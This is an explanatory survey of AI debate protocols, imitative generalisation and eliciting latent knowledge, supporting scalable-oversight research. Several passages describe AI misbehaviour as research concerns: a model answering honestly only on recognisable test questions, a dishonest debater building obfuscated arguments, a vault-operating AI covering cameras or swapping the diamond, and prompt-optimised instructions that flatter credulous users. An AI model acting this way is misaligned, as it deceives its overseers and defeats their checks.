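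The main drawback is that somebody has to write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same work, considers an AI system that has learned efficient shortcuts during training. If it solves a problem in 1,000 of its own steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. Alice would have much less to write if she wrote down only her own 1,000 steps, let Bob pick one, and then wrote out the 1,000 human steps behind it.

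That would take 2,000 steps if Bob knew which one to pick. But a dishonest Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can settle, one of which is false. Bob then has to examine the justification for each claim, which brings the total back to a million steps.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on. He would give her a similar problem that he had built around a secret solution. In the RSA debate, for instance, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the result. If she failed, the judge would have reason to doubt her confident claims about factors. The test works only for some kinds of problem.

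### Asking for probabilities

The protocols described so far require the honest debater to point to a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes that requirement. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim. In every round, she earns a reward if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses reward if they contradict it in the other direction. At the end, the judge decides whether the final sub-claim is true, which shows how far off Bob's last estimate was.

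In the RSA debate, Alice might divide the possible factors into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain the one that matters, and claim that each range is empty. Bob says that exactly one claim is false but that he has no idea which, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice has no idea either, so she can't pick out an estimate that is wrong. If she divides one of the ranges into ten again, Bob gives each new claim a 99 per cent chance. She still can't improve on his estimates, so her expected winnings stay close to zero.

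If Alice is honest, Bob has to deny something true. She knows the answers to her sub-claims and always picks the one where his estimate is furthest off to continue the debate. Either he keeps denying the truth until the judge contradicts him at a leaf claim, or he starts giving accurate estimates, which contradict his earlier ones. The stakes rise with every round, so Alice then gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

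This fails if a true conclusion depends on too many things at once. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them essential. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 99 per cent chance of being right. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but together they imply that her conclusion is false. Alice can win very little by correcting them. If her argument were instead an obfuscated one with one false step in 100, Bob's estimates would be exactly right. Neither the judge nor Bob could tell the two cases apart, and Alice loses in both.

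The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable. This means that if each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. The number ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims. It is 100 in the argument with 100 essential steps, so a one per cent chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion completely. Without stability, a dishonest Alice still does badly on average, but fewer true answers can win.

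Brown-Cohen and Irving, two of the protocol's designers, explain in a shorter account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The judge also needs some reason to think the evidence is independent, since three newspaper reports that all copied the same news agency are little stronger evidence than one.

Barnes replied that the mathematics impressed her but that the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always seen the problem as telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and under this protocol both lose. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. The protocol's designers suggest that debaters could express mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs,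 and keep debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Bob's success is guaranteed only on average over many questions. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims in one split, so ten sub-claims give a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing the strategy needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

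### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues there.

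In their example, an AI agent doing social science has to justify a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50. Alice claims that 66 of them support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad. He picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of catching her in a lie. Ten such checks would catch her about 95 per cent of the time.

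If Alice claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would overturn the majority. Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with one check, and he must check all 50 to be sure that none is false. The new protocol lets him object to the narrow margin instead of checking. Li and colleagues think this is a natural rule for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgments, because an argument that one doubtful judgment could reverse deserves suspicion anyway.

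The measure of sensitivity is again ρ, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. In the example, ρ is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. If all 99 had to support the assumption, ρ would be 99. When a claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim below it. In a tree with d levels, he has to do this d times in a row, so his chance of ending at a false leaf claim is at least 1 in ρᵈ. The number of debates needed to catch a lie reliably grows in proportion to ρᵈ, whereas a judge checking every leaf claim would have to check qᵈ of them.

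Suppose the verdict on each paper rests on a majority of 99 pieces of evidence, and the verdict on each piece rests on a majority of 99 more. With three levels, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaf claims. If Alice claims a two-thirds majority every time, ρᵈ is 4³ = 64, and about 300 debates, each checking one leaf claim, will catch a false conclusion 99 per cent of the time. If she claims 50 out of 99 every time, ρᵈ is 50³ = 125,000. Random checking saves no work when every sub-claim is essential.

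This result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, which covers the same class of problems. It holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on how Alice plays. Alice still has to know the correct answer to every sub-claim in her argument, but Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together.

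Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better as long as it treats human judgment as a black box. To see why, suppose all 50 papers support the assumption, and Bob and the judge check ten of them. If one of the other 40 were flawed, those ten would look the same and Alice could say the same things, but the correct verdict would be the opposite. Bob and the judge can't rule this out without checking most of the remaining papers. With several levels of splitting, the work required at each level multiplies, and the minimum total again grows like ρᵈ.

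The proof assumes that the only way to find out what a person would say about a paper is to ask, and that the answer gives no information about any other paper. Mathematicians can get around this limit for ordinary computations, whose rules anyone can read, by rewriting them in terms of polynomials, for which a single false claim produces errors almost everywhere. In the simplest case, two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so checking a random point will almost certainly show that they differ. A wrong verdict on one paper doesn't produce errors in the verdicts on other papers, so it can't be detected this way.

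Applying this method to human judgment would require something like the code that produces it, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a result from *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that assumes more, in which a single AI system proves its answer without an opponent. The single-system method works if the outcome still holds when a small share of the human answers are wrong, or if the answers follow a simple polynomial pattern, which nobody has shown for expert opinions on research papers.

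### An attempt at training

These theorems describe what debaters could do, but training may not produce debaters that do it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Both debaters started as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in others. Larger commercial models judged the leaf claims in place of a human. The estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to these judges' verdicts, and the prover earned rewards for finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

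Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly changed during training, so a frozen copy would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near one half.

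Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They say scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but the experiment gives little support for that. The models they trained are very small by the standards of 2026 and struggled to produce coherent sub-claims. The larger ones did no better, but 120 rounds of training took four days for the 8-billion-parameter model, which left little room for experiment. Guan and Hou do not think the results refute the protocol. They kept the argument trees shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments directly, so the study cannot show whether the protocol resists such arguments.

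It is therefore still unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise between capable AI debaters. In the discussion under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes thought it plausible that her recipe fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would like to see experiments with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and would require them to reach the correct answer with very high reliability, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

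### The argument still has to exist

All these protocols need an argument whose leaf claims a person can judge. Doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write it out in full. In the other two protocols the debaters explore only part of it, but an honest Alice must still be able to keep splitting her claim until the pieces make sense to a person, and to answer each piece correctly. Her argument must also be stable. Barnes doubts that debaters will have such an argument for everything they know, and mentions unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without translated examples.

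She also wrote that a better protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it, and let them win with long, delicate arguments in those cases. Even that, she wrote, would not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows rather than what people would believe. A model may know things for which no human-understandable argument exists.

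## Can debate test knowledge that rests on intuition from many examples?

Barnes and Christiano worked under the hypothesis that a person or a model can know something in broadly two ways: by reasoning step by step, as in a proof, or by learning from data and generalising, as a child learns to tell dogs from cats. Debate checks steps, but a neural network learns from data, and much of what it learns may never take the form of steps. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a rule of thumb that seemed reasonable at the start and that training gradually strengthened because it kept working, which would leave the model with an intuition but no argument for it.

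Intuition causes trouble for debate when it is the only evidence for a claim. If a chess player senses that a sacrifice wins, however, two debaters can play out the moves in front of a judge, so the judge doesn't have to rely on the player's intuition.

### A hunch about a patient

Suppose a model has learned from the records of about a million hospital patients, and two copies of it, Alice and Bob, debate whether a patient with normal readings will get worse overnight. Alice says yes, because patients like this one often got worse. Bob says that patients like this one usually went home in the morning. The judge, a doctor, understands both claims but has no way to choose between them.

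In principle, they could settle this the same way as the debate over primes. Alice would state how often her hunch was right across all the records, and they would keep halving the disputed part until the judge had one patient to look up. Barnes considered this kind of debate and concluded that it is too demanding for the debaters, because they would have to remember how well the hunch did on every part of the training data, and an efficient learner discards that information as it goes. Bob may be sure that Alice's total is too high without knowing which half contains the excess, as with an obfuscated argument. The debaters could go through the data again, but they would have to do so every time one of them relied on an intuition.

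Even with the records, the judge would have to let the debaters decide which past patients count as similar, because "patients like this one" has no definition outside the network. Each debater would choose the comparison that suits its side.

Barnes saw some hope that debate training might make a model's reasoning more transparent to itself, because debate rewards convincing explanations. People may lose track of their own reasons only because keeping track of them was never very useful. This is conjecture, and even a model that can explain its reasoning better can't recover data it has discarded.

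### What a track record can show

People can assess an experienced doctor's hunches by how often they have come true, without asking the doctor to prove them. A judge could do the same with a model, using patients whose outcomes the judge knows and the model doesn't.

Such a test can be very informative. Suppose the model predicts the outcomes for 300 randomly chosen patients and gets all of them right. If it were wrong about at least one patient in 100, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The judge can therefore be fairly confident that the model's error rate on such patients is below 1 per cent, without understanding how it works. The model's hunches can be useful even if they are much less accurate than this. If it got 240 of the 300 right and experienced doctors got 180, the judge would have a good reason to listen to it.

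In a debate, however, Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and share the same record of 300 successes, so the judge can't use that record to tell which of them is defending the model's actual prediction. The record does give the judge a reason to ask the model directly, when it has nothing to gain from either answer. The judge then has to know whether the model will be as accurate and honest on questions that nobody can check.

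A model's record is weak evidence about new kinds of case. If all 300 patients were adults, the model has no record on children, and its error rate on them could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Testing it on another 30,000 adults wouldn't narrow that range. People will often want an AI system's judgment on matters with no settled cases, such as the effects of a policy that no country has tried.

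Models that learn from the same examples can also behave differently in situations the examples don't cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents discussing intended values, with a different set of values for each model. They then gave both models identical fine-tuning, the late stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. The two models generalised to different values. Someone who studied only the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted the difference.

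A model may also have a reason to mislead the judge. If it can recognise test questions, it can answer those honestly and lie on the rest. Choosing the test questions at random from the questions people want answered makes this harder, but a model that fails rarely can still pass. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an example in the discussion under Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020). Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, people will later ask 10,000 more, and the model gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, chosen at random. It has about a 90 per cent chance of passing the test without a disaster, and then about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Christiano agreed that testing on a random sample guarantees only good average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training need a separate remedy.

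### Searching for the lessons in the data

*Learning the prior* was an attempt to deal with new kinds of cases. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explained a simplified version called imitative generalisation, in which a machine goes through the data but people decide how the lessons from the data extend to new cases.

Christiano develops the idea through an example in which an organisation has old forecasting questions with known answers and new ones about the coming years. If there are few of both, a person can learn from the old questions and forecast the new ones. If there are too many new questions, the person can forecast a random sample of them, and a model can learn to imitate those forecasts and forecast the rest. The model only has to generalise from some of the new questions to others of the same kind.

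If there are also too many old questions to read, the person needs a summary of their lessons. Christiano calls this summary z. It might contain a few rules for extending trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. A machine searches for the z with the highest value of

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how likely a person thinks z is before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to answer y on question x if they assumed z was true. The sum runs over all the old questions and their known answers. A good z is therefore plausible in itself and would have led people to the right answers. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, with human judgments for both the prior and the likelihood of the data. A person only has to consider one old question at a time. Models learn to imitate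 both kinds of judgment, so the search can use these judgments as often as necessary. Because people are bad at giving exact probabilities, Barnes suggests asking them which of two hypotheses is more plausible.

In Barnes's example, the task is to label photographs of dogs by breed. The people doing it know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary network may learn that a photograph with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. That rule works for the huskies on snow but fails for those on grass.

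Here z is a set of written instructions for identifying breeds. The figures below are invented to show how the search would compare three instructions using 100 photographs of huskies. Someone following either of the first two gives the label "husky" a probability of 90 per cent on each photograph, and someone following the third gives it 10 per cent. The scores are base-10 logarithms, so a total closer to zero is better.

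| Instruction | Prior | Score for the prior | Score for the photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | −3.0 | −4.6 | −7.6 |
| A husky is any picture that is mostly white in its lower half | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6.0 | −4.6 | −10.6 |
| A husky is a small dog with short hair | 1 in 1,000 | −3.0 | −100.0 | −103.0 |

The data rule out the idea that "husky" means a small dog, but they fit both a wolf-like dog and a white picture. People can choose between those two because they know that a breed's name normally refers to the animal, not the ground under it. They then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final network learns from those labels. The sample includes correctly labelled huskies on grass, so the network doesn't have to generalise from huskies on snow.

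Human judgment has less influence than this example may suggest. If the rule about white pictures had led people to give "husky" a probability of 97 per cent on each photograph, the rule would have won with a total of −7.3. Even with only 100 photographs, a slightly better fit is enough to cancel a thousandfold difference in plausibility. With millions of examples, people's sense of what is plausible will matter only when hypotheses fit the data almost equally well.

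If the method worked, debaters could cite z instead of their intuitions. In the hospital debate, z would contain an entry on what tends to happen to patients with this combination of signs. Alice and Bob could argue about what the entry implies, and the machine would go through the million records once instead of once per dispute. Barnes told Filan that a debate could then end either in a step of reasoning or in a statement recorded in z that the data support.

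### What z could be made of

All this depends on finding a suitable form for z, which Barnes treats as the core difficulty. The form must let z hold whatever a neural network could learn from the data, let people understand it, and let a computer search for it efficiently.

One option is to write the knowledge down as text. Sometimes a short text is enough. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a long record of planetary movements, which the laws of physics compress into very little. Dog breeds are harder to capture in text, because showing someone a few huskies teaches them more than a description does. Writing down everything a vision network has learned about images would take an extremely long text. Barnes finds it much less clear how to help people understand instructions about how proteins fold. Searching for a good text is also difficult. Training improves a network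 by small numerical adjustments, but there is no equally simple way to tell which change to a paragraph would improve it. Christiano suggested training a model to imitate how people propose and revise hypotheses, and using it to guide the search.

If z is very long, people will need help to read it, and Christiano originally planned to use debate for this. Suppose z is a whole library, and two debaters argue about what to predict for one patient. They assume that everything in the library is true and quote the few passages that matter, so the judge never reads the rest. This seems like a feasible way to use z, provided that debate itself works.

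Judging whether z is plausible in the first place is harder, because it depends on the whole library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a detailed review of the idea, starts from the chance that every statement in z is true. If z contained 1,000 unrelated statements, each 99 per cent likely, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 23,000. Real statements overlap, so the actual chance depends on how they are connected, but a judge can consider only a few at a time.

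Judging a few statements at a time may not be enough, as an example with a four-sided die shows. Consider the statements "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4". Any two of them are both true with probability one quarter, and so are all three, because each pair holds only when the result is 1. Now replace the last statement with "the result is 2 or 3". Any two are still both true with probability one quarter, but all three can never be true together. A judge who examined only pairs would see the same probabilities for a coherent theory and an impossible one, and a dishonest debater could quote them to support the impossible theory. The same can happen with larger groups of statements. Irving had hoped that judgments about small groups would be enough to assess the whole, but according to the review, researchers would first have to understand when they are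 not.

Another option is to let z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do (for example, neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears). People could then leave low-level work to the network and reason from the features it detects. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. With only a text to follow, the person would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel, but an annotated network could detect pointed ears and a fluffy coat for them.

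The notes have to be true, and the training data don't guarantee that they are. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector", people who relied on that note would still classify every training photograph correctly. The defence is again the human prior, because a person who saw the detector respond to white ground and not to ears, tail or fur would find the note implausible. But they would have to understand the network's structure well enough to notice this.

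The hypothesis "copy whatever this large network says" defeats the purpose of the search. It fits the data extremely well but explains nothing, so people would again have to trust a network on new cases. Barnes wants people to give it a low prior, so that a z that reveals more of the network's structure will beat it. She told Filan it was still very unclear how to represent knowledge so that such a z exists and a search can find it. She thought the direction was right but that no version they had in mind seemed likely to work.

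Christiano conceded two other problems in the 2020 post. The search may be much harder than training a network on the data in the ordinary way. And if z is only a few pages long, the forecasts won't even match those of a person who has practised on the old questions for years. Developers would then have to give up performance to use the method, and many might prefer the ordinary network.

### What became of the idea

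About a year after his post, Christiano wrote in its comments that z would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network, and that he had moved away from the idea of a huge text that another model summarises. In April 2022, Irving likewise expected z to end up as a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that imitative generalisation may then become the same project as reading a model's internals. Near the end, its author considers whether it is time to give up and remains undecided.

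In his reply to the review, Irving doubted that anyone could convey a model's statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. Either the simplified account must be close enough to the full one that the difference falls within safety margins, or researchers must both solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and find a way to restrict the model to acting on what people can read.

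A related method gives some evidence about z as text. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a project begun in summer 2025, changed a language model's written instructions instead of its weights, so what the model learned was stored as text. One model carried out tasks, and another read the results and proposed better instructions, keeping those that earned the most reward. The researchers deliberately chose rewards that encouraged bad behaviour. In one test, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically and correcting those of users who checked its advice.

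The resulting instructions openly directed the model to classify each user as a sceptic or a believer and to respond accordingly. A model that learned the same task through ordinary training very rarely mentioned the distinction in its written reasoning. Deleting the objectionable passages from the instructions stopped the behaviour. Deleting them resembles applying the human prior at the end of the search instead of during it.

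The results also support the worry that some knowledge can't be put into text. In two of the three tests, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training. The researchers suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in words, though they still see plenty of room for improvement. Readable text could also mislead, because in a few cases harmless-looking phrases survived the deletion and still encouraged the bad behaviour. For example, an instruction to use words such as "neurological" and "quantum" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience, an effect a person could miss even if they understood every word of the instruction.

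### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Most earlier theorems about debate treat a model's advantage over people as computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner, argues that the advantage is more likely to come from learned facts about the world that people don't know. The argument relies on a widely held thesis that a standard theoretical computer, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If that is true, even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems such as those in PSPACE. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned which cases occur in nature.

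Computation still matters under this argument, because a system that works a million times faster than a person has a large advantage on ordinary problems too. But if learning matters as much as the paper suggests, a theory of debate has to explain how the debaters come to know the answers.

The paper therefore models debate as a series of rounds. In each round, the Proposer receives a question and answers it, then exchanges arguments with the Responder, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they are facing. The judge's way of deciding determines the right answer to each question, which is the one the Proposer could defend against every possible reply. The debaters see the verdicts but are never told the right answers, and the theory counts the Proposer's wrong answers.

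Rewarding debaters for winning gives them poor guidance in this setting. In the worst case, the Proposer is always right and has an unbeatable argument, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Judged by wins, all the Responder's strategies are then equally good, including never raising a serious objection. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds that a debater lost but could have won had it known the judge, a number they call the debater's regret.

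Even with this improvement, debaters who compete can fail where debaters who cooperate would succeed. In the paper's example, one question recurs. The judge always announces its right answer, whatever the debaters argue, but the debaters don't know that answer at the start. Every other question is new, and its right answer is always "no". To defend that answer, the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments this judge will find convincing. If it guesses wrong, the Responder can get a "yes" from the judge.

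Partners who want to answer correctly will say "no" to every new question, even when the verdict goes against them. They get the recurring question wrong at most once, because the first verdict reveals its answer. A Proposer trying to limit its regret can't avoid losing about half the rounds if all the questions are new, so it does no worse by this standard if it answers the recurring question at random every time. If that question comes up 1,000 times, it will give about 500 wrong answers.

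The example shows only that the usual way of measuring performance doesn't force opponents to learn. They are still able to, since a Proposer that remembered the first verdict would have the same worst case and would make at most one mistake on the recurring question. Cooperation also assumes that both systems are trying to find the right answer, which debate was designed to avoid assuming. If a model is trying to mislead the judge, a partner with the same aim has no reason to expose it.

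The results on mistaken judges are more worrying, because they hold even when the debaters cooperate. In one example, the debaters choose their arguments at random, and a judge who follows the correct rule reaches the right verdict three times out of four. If the debaters answer with the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many rounds there are. But if the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say, the right verdict appears only half the time (two thirds of three quarters). The verdicts then carry no information, so the debaters can do no better than guess at random.

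A few errors by the judge can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the debaters, even when the errors don't hide the truth completely. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments for "yes", and the right answer is "yes" only if one of them would convince the judge. The debaters can try two arguments in each round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" in the meantime, they make 10 mistakes. But if the judge may wrongly reject the convincing argument up to five times, the debaters have to try each argument six times to rule it out. That takes 120 rounds, and they make 60 mistakes.

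Let d be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters may have to make without using randomness when every verdict is correct, and let k be the number of wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any d there are cases in which every strategy makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. They also describe a randomised strategy that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Wrong verdicts can add more mistakes in debate because the debaters never see the right answers and can't tell a mistaken verdict from a bad argument.

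These are worst-case results for invented judges, so they don't predict how many errors a real training run could tolerate. The model also doesn't cover a hunch that nobody can put into an argument, because its definition of a right answer guarantees that the Proposer has an argument that would defeat every reply.

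## What if the AI describes the world in concepts people do not have?

A model can make accurate predictions using variables that match no human word. Its users may not care about those variables and may only want a plain fact that the model has already worked out. Getting the model to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem and argues that debate would not solve it even if researchers overcame every other difficulty with debate.

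### The vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that protects a diamond. Its owner doesn't know how to operate them well enough to stop a clever robber, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and a search program looks for the actions whose video would get the best rating.

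Some of the system's possible plans would cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place, or would swap the diamond for a fake. The predicted videos for these plans look perfect, so the search may choose one of them. But the predictor must have represented the screen in some way to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after a robber had taken the real one.

The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find ways to fool those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. They add a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. To train the reporter, they let a weak AI system operate the vault. Its attempts at tampering are clumsy, so people watching the video can tell what happened and label the answers correctly.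 They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues explore how this could fail by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net has a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z). The human's net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

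A reporter called the direct translator converts one description into the other. Suppose the vault spans 0 to 10 metres in x and y and 0 to 4 metres in height. The translator searches the positions for the diamond. If the diamond is at (5, 5, 1), all three coordinates are within the vault's limits, so the translator answers "inside". If it is at (60, 5, 1), the first coordinate is too large, so the translator answers "not inside", whatever the camera shows.

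Another reporter, the human simulator, ignores the positions. It takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | Diamond's position | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | (5, 5, 1) | Diamond in place | Inside | Inside |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | (60, 5, 1) | Diamond gone | Not inside | Not inside |
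| A robber takes it behind a screen showing old video | (60, 5, 1) | Diamond in place | Inside the vault's limits? No: not inside | Inside |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, because people would label the third wrongly. The reporters give identical answers on the training cases and earn identical scores, so the scores can't determine which reporter training will produce. If a hidden theft does get into the data, a person who has seen only the video labels it "inside", so the human simulator's answer is scored as correct and the direct translator's true answer is scored as wrong.

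If the reporter is a human simulator, the owner is no better off than before. The search will still favour any plan that would fool a person, because the reporter will give the same wrong answers that person would.

Developers could try to break the tie by favouring the shorter program. In the vault example, the translator needs only a few comparisons of coordinates, while the simulator needs a whole model of how a person interprets video. But Christiano and colleagues point out that this advantage can disappear as predictors grow. If the predictor models molecules, then atoms, then physical fields, each new layer makes the translator longer, while the simulator stays the same size. Favouring the faster program has a similar weakness, because even a simple question may be slow to translate when the predictor has 10¹³ variables.

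A more promising test compares answers across cases. If two robberies are nearly identical but the edge of the screen is visible in only one, a human simulator reports a theft only in that one, which should make people suspicious. Christiano and colleagues compare this to questioning witnesses who can't communicate, which is also the idea behind cross-examination in debate. They worry that a reporter could learn to look consistent to a human checker without being truthful. But they call their argument for this far from watertight, and leave open whether some consistency test would make honesty the easiest strategy.

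### Human questions, foreign reasons

Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the part of ELK that involves matching the predictor's variables to human concepts. They define it as the special case in which the predictor reasons by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, so the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. Real networks are messier, and Christiano and colleagues did not know whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

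People can ask questions and understand the answers in human terms, even when explaining those answers requires concepts they don't have. Suppose the system corrupts the camera's memory using an effect in transistors that no physicist has described. The owner might need years of study to understand how the theft worked, but can easily understand that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out questions whose answers would be debatable. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake, the diamond is clearly not in the room. If someone replaces its atoms one by one, people might disagree whether it is still the same diamond. They would be satisfied with a reporter that answered correctly only in the clear cases. Xu, in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, likewise accepts not understanding much of what an AI system is thinking if it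 answers a narrow set of questions well enough for people to judge the consequences of its actions.

A model might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or it might predict society from principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which the model's internal workings don't resemble anything people would recognise as a concept, though they offer this only as a possibility.

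### What debate adds, and where it stops

Debate is meant to produce better training labels. The simplest way to improve the labels is to have a person operate the vault and label the results, since someone who has planned a trick knows what happened even if an observer doesn't. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong, so training will no longer favour it.

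Training could still favour a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses. It would be right about every trick a person could devise but would miss the transistor attack, because nobody can put an example of that attack in the training data.

People could use AI assistants to learn more about the world, including about transistors. Debate is one method that might keep these assistants honest. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate works, so the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as they can. The operator can then devise and label attacks that no unaided person would have thought of.

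The objection is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, makes whatever numerical changes improve the predictions, while science improves predictions through changes that people understand. Nothing guarantees that the two acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. Training it to predict how proteins fold could take much less compute than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, so biologists might end up with excellent predictions and very little understanding of where they came from.

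This matters because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the predictor. If the predictor cost $100 million, for example, another $5 million for an honest reporter might be acceptable, but not another $10 billion. Within the smaller budget, the assistants may be able to explain most of what the predictor knows but not the transistor effect. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people will be right on every case they can label, but will still say that the diamond is safe when the system uses the effect to steal it.

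Explaining nearly everything may not be enough, because the search selects whichever plan gets the best rating. Suppose the reporter judges all but one of a million plans correctly, and the best of these has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the diamond safe. If the remaining plan removes the diamond but appears certain to keep it safe, a thorough search will choose that plan.

Imitative generalisation might avoid the slowness of science by searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. But the picture that predicts best may no longer include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every video correctly without being able to tell whether anything had been stolen.

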